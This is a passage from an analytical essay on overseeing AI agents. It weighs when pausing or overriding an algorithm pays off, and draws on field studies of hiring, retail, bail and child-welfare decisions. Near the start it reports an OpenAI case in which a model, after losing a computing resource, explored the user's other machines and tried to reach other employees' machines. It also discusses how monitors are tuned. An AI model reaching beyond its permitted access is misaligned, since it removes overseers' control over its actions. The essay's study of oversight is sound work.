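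This kind of tuning can also go too far. Users notice needless interruptions and have reason to complain, but they may never learn about a harm that the monitor missed. A company that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will tend to make them too permissive. OpenAI partly guarded against this by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved and rerunning it with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

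In one of these low-severity cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It then began exploring the same user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. OpenAI's remark that it did this "without a good reason to do so" is a noseeum judgement.

The judgement is probably correct, because OpenAI's staff know their own systems well, the action was fairly simple, and they had time to review it afterwards. The model may have been looking for the missing resource, but that would explain the search without justifying it. The same judgement would be harder to defend if it were about a single step in one of the model's mathematical proofs.

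OpenAI also didn't need the judgement to object to what the model did. If nobody had given the model permission to use other employees' machines, the monitor could have paused it on that ground alone, however good the model's reason was.

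## Field studies of people overriding algorithms that know more

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures don't measure how much good work their blocks and pauses prevent. Economists have estimated this kind of loss for older, simpler algorithms, which recommend a decision that a person can accept or *override*. In studies of hiring, retail and bail, overrides mostly made results worse.

### Hiring and stock decisions

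In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that used a proprietary formula to rate each applicant green (the best), yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

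The researchers mainly measured how long new workers stayed, since the median worker left after 99 days and the firms spent weeks training each one. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. But managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

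If managers made exceptions because they had information the test lacked, the people they chose should have stayed longer than the better-rated applicants they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could compare the two groups because managers hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. Data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the hires, showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

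The study wasn't an experiment. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant said no. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

A randomised experiment at a car parts retailer gives firmer evidence. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha examine 4,397 products that the retailer's software had flagged for removal from stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The software probably had less useful sales history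 for those products, while a merchant might have known that a particular car was becoming popular.

### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; journal version 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. A simple points system scores how likely each defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

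It is hard to tell whether judges were right to jail a defendant, because a defendant in jail can't miss court. Someone overseeing an AI has the same problem, since stopping an action usually hides whether it would have done harm. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants that judge released, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone had been released. A company could do something similar by assigning an agent's proposals to reviewers at random, provided some reviewers permit nearly everything.

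The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so no judge looked worse just for being lenient. The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

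The averages suggest that the judges' doubts were a poor guide to risk. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. Among the 83% they did release, 15.9% did. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so if released, which means the judges were, on average, jailing safer people than they released. In terms of Bayes' rule, a decision to detain had a likelihood ratio below 1. The 9% estimate is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

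### Why some overrides work

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues think the judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances when setting bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

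The less skilled judges also put too much weight on weak evidence, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on more predictive facts. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. An engineer who has just dealt with a disastrous deletion might similarly start halting harmless ones.

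The better judges would be hard to identify beforehand. Years of experience made no significant difference, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases was a better guide, predicting performance in the second half fairly well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, treats the explanation based on extra information as suggestive because the study covered only 62 judges.

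*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which roughly two-thirds of advisers' interventions also plausibly relied on information that the algorithm lacked. But people with extra information may still use it badly. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read candidates.

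People also override algorithms for reasons unrelated to the decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) examines workers who relied less on AI recommendations because they worried about their image. The drop was as large as if a comparison group had overruled 14% of the recommendations it accepted.

Putting decision-makers under more scrutiny may not improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. An overseer who is blamed for visible accidents, but not for lost work, might likewise halt more actions without getting better at choosing which ones to halt.

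### When the algorithm is wrong

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The county later found that a fault had made the software read some records as zero, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) tests whether staff followed these wrong scores, using data on 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

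The software marked the most serious reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of the marked reports, but 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers then found grounds to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

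The staff could do this without understanding the software, which gave no reasons for its scores. They had the call itself and the original records, including those the software had misread, and they had learned to judge cases before the software existed. They also had to decide what to do about each report, unlike the paid testers who clicked through one permission prompt after another. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

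The result has limits. Staff still investigated most of the reports that the software had marked by mistake. A "wrong" score here is one that the software miscalculated, and even the correct score could have been a poor guide to a particular family. Staff may not have noticed any errors, and may just have weighed the same records that the correct score would have reflected. The lesson for an overseer is that independent access to the facts can make up for not knowing an algorithm's reasons.

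### Professionals and newer systems

Research from 2026 provides better evidence of how often doctors disagree with software than of whether they are right to. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists over five years as they used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Disagreement fell sharply, then levelled off, so the radiologists neither ignored the system nor deferred to it completely. They accepted its all-clears more readily than its alarms, which makes sense if the alarms are often false but could be dangerous if the system misses clots.

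Doctors override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a position paper. The paper argues that each override is valuable evidence about what an expert would prefer for a particular patient, although people usually blame overrides on badly designed alerts or tired doctors. This is a good reason to record overrides and what happened afterwards. But a doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it produces the same record as one who has thought about it carefully, so training a system on every override would teach it some of the doctors' carelessness too.

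### Replacing a decision and pausing it

A manager who hires a yellow applicant in place of a green one replaces the test's recommendation with their own judgment, which improves the result only if that judgment is better. An overseer who pauses an AI agent's action doesn't need better judgment than the agent, as long as the pause is likely to reveal something useful.

In the earlier folder example, permitting the deletion was worth 4.5 hours on average, and waiting a day to investigate was worth 7.5. Suppose the engineer instead deletes a folder she chooses herself, with the same possible gain and loss. If her choices are harmful 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the agent's, replacing the agent's choice with hers is worth −1 hour on average. She should still pause the agent's deletion, even though she is worse than the agent at judging which folders to delete.

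The overrides in the field studies differ in this respect:

| Override | What happens next | Closest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a yellow applicant over a green one | The manager's choice gets the job | Replacing the action |
| Keeping a product that the software would remove | The product stays in the store | Halting the action |
| Detaining a defendant whom the algorithm would release | The defendant stays in jail | Halting the action, with a serious harm if the judge is wrong |
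| Investigating a report with a low risk score | A social worker visits the family, then decides | Flagging the action |

Only the override in the bottom row leads to an investigation before anyone makes the final decision, and it comes from the study with the best results. That fits the case for flagging, but one study can't establish it, since the hotline staff also had unusually good access to the facts. An investigation can also do harm, especially to a family that has done nothing wrong.

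The retail and bail results are more worrying for a policy of halting, because they show that even experienced people who believe they know something extra can lose a lot by stopping an algorithm's good decisions. But the bail judges could see which facts went into the scores, and none of these studies separates overrides by people who saw no reason for a recommendation from overrides by people who understood the reason and disagreed. The losses from halting only unexplained actions could be larger or smaller than these studies found.

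### Rare and irreversible harms

All of these algorithms make one kind of recommendation within a fixed task, and their designers had checked them against past results. Nobody suspected that the hiring test had goals that conflicted with the firm's, and it couldn't change its ratings to avoid being overruled by a sceptical manager. An overseer has less reason to defer to a new agent that has uncertain goals and can choose among many kinds of action.

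Most of the errors were also limited. A poor hire leaves after a few weeks, and an unpopular car part takes up shelf space. Bail and child welfare decisions can have irreversible results, but these studies weren't designed to measure the rarest and worst of them. When Angelova and colleagues weighted crimes by their cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But to be conservative, they used the lowest available cost in each category, so all crimes against people were given the cost of an assault. A judge unusually good at preventing murders would therefore have received little credit for it.

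Even a large study can easily miss an overseer's effect on rare disasters. If 1 decision in 10,000 led to a disaster, a study as large as the bail study would include about four. If overrides prevented half of them, the difference could easily be chance. But preventing two disasters might matter more than all the ordinary losses from overrides. Suppose an overseer's interventions reduced the value of an agent's work by 5.77%, as the merchants' overrides did with profitability. The interventions would still be worthwhile if, more often than about once every 17 years, they prevented a disaster that would have destroyed a full year's value.

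People may also be much better at catching extreme errors than at improving ordinary decisions. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a pricing algorithm that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Even someone worse than the software at setting ordinary prices could have stopped both errors. A retailer could let the software set everyday prices and require approval for any price far outside the usual range. This works less well for an agent whose most harmful actions look ordinary. If an agent is deleting folders, for example, one that the company needs may have a similar name and size to a thousand that it doesn't.
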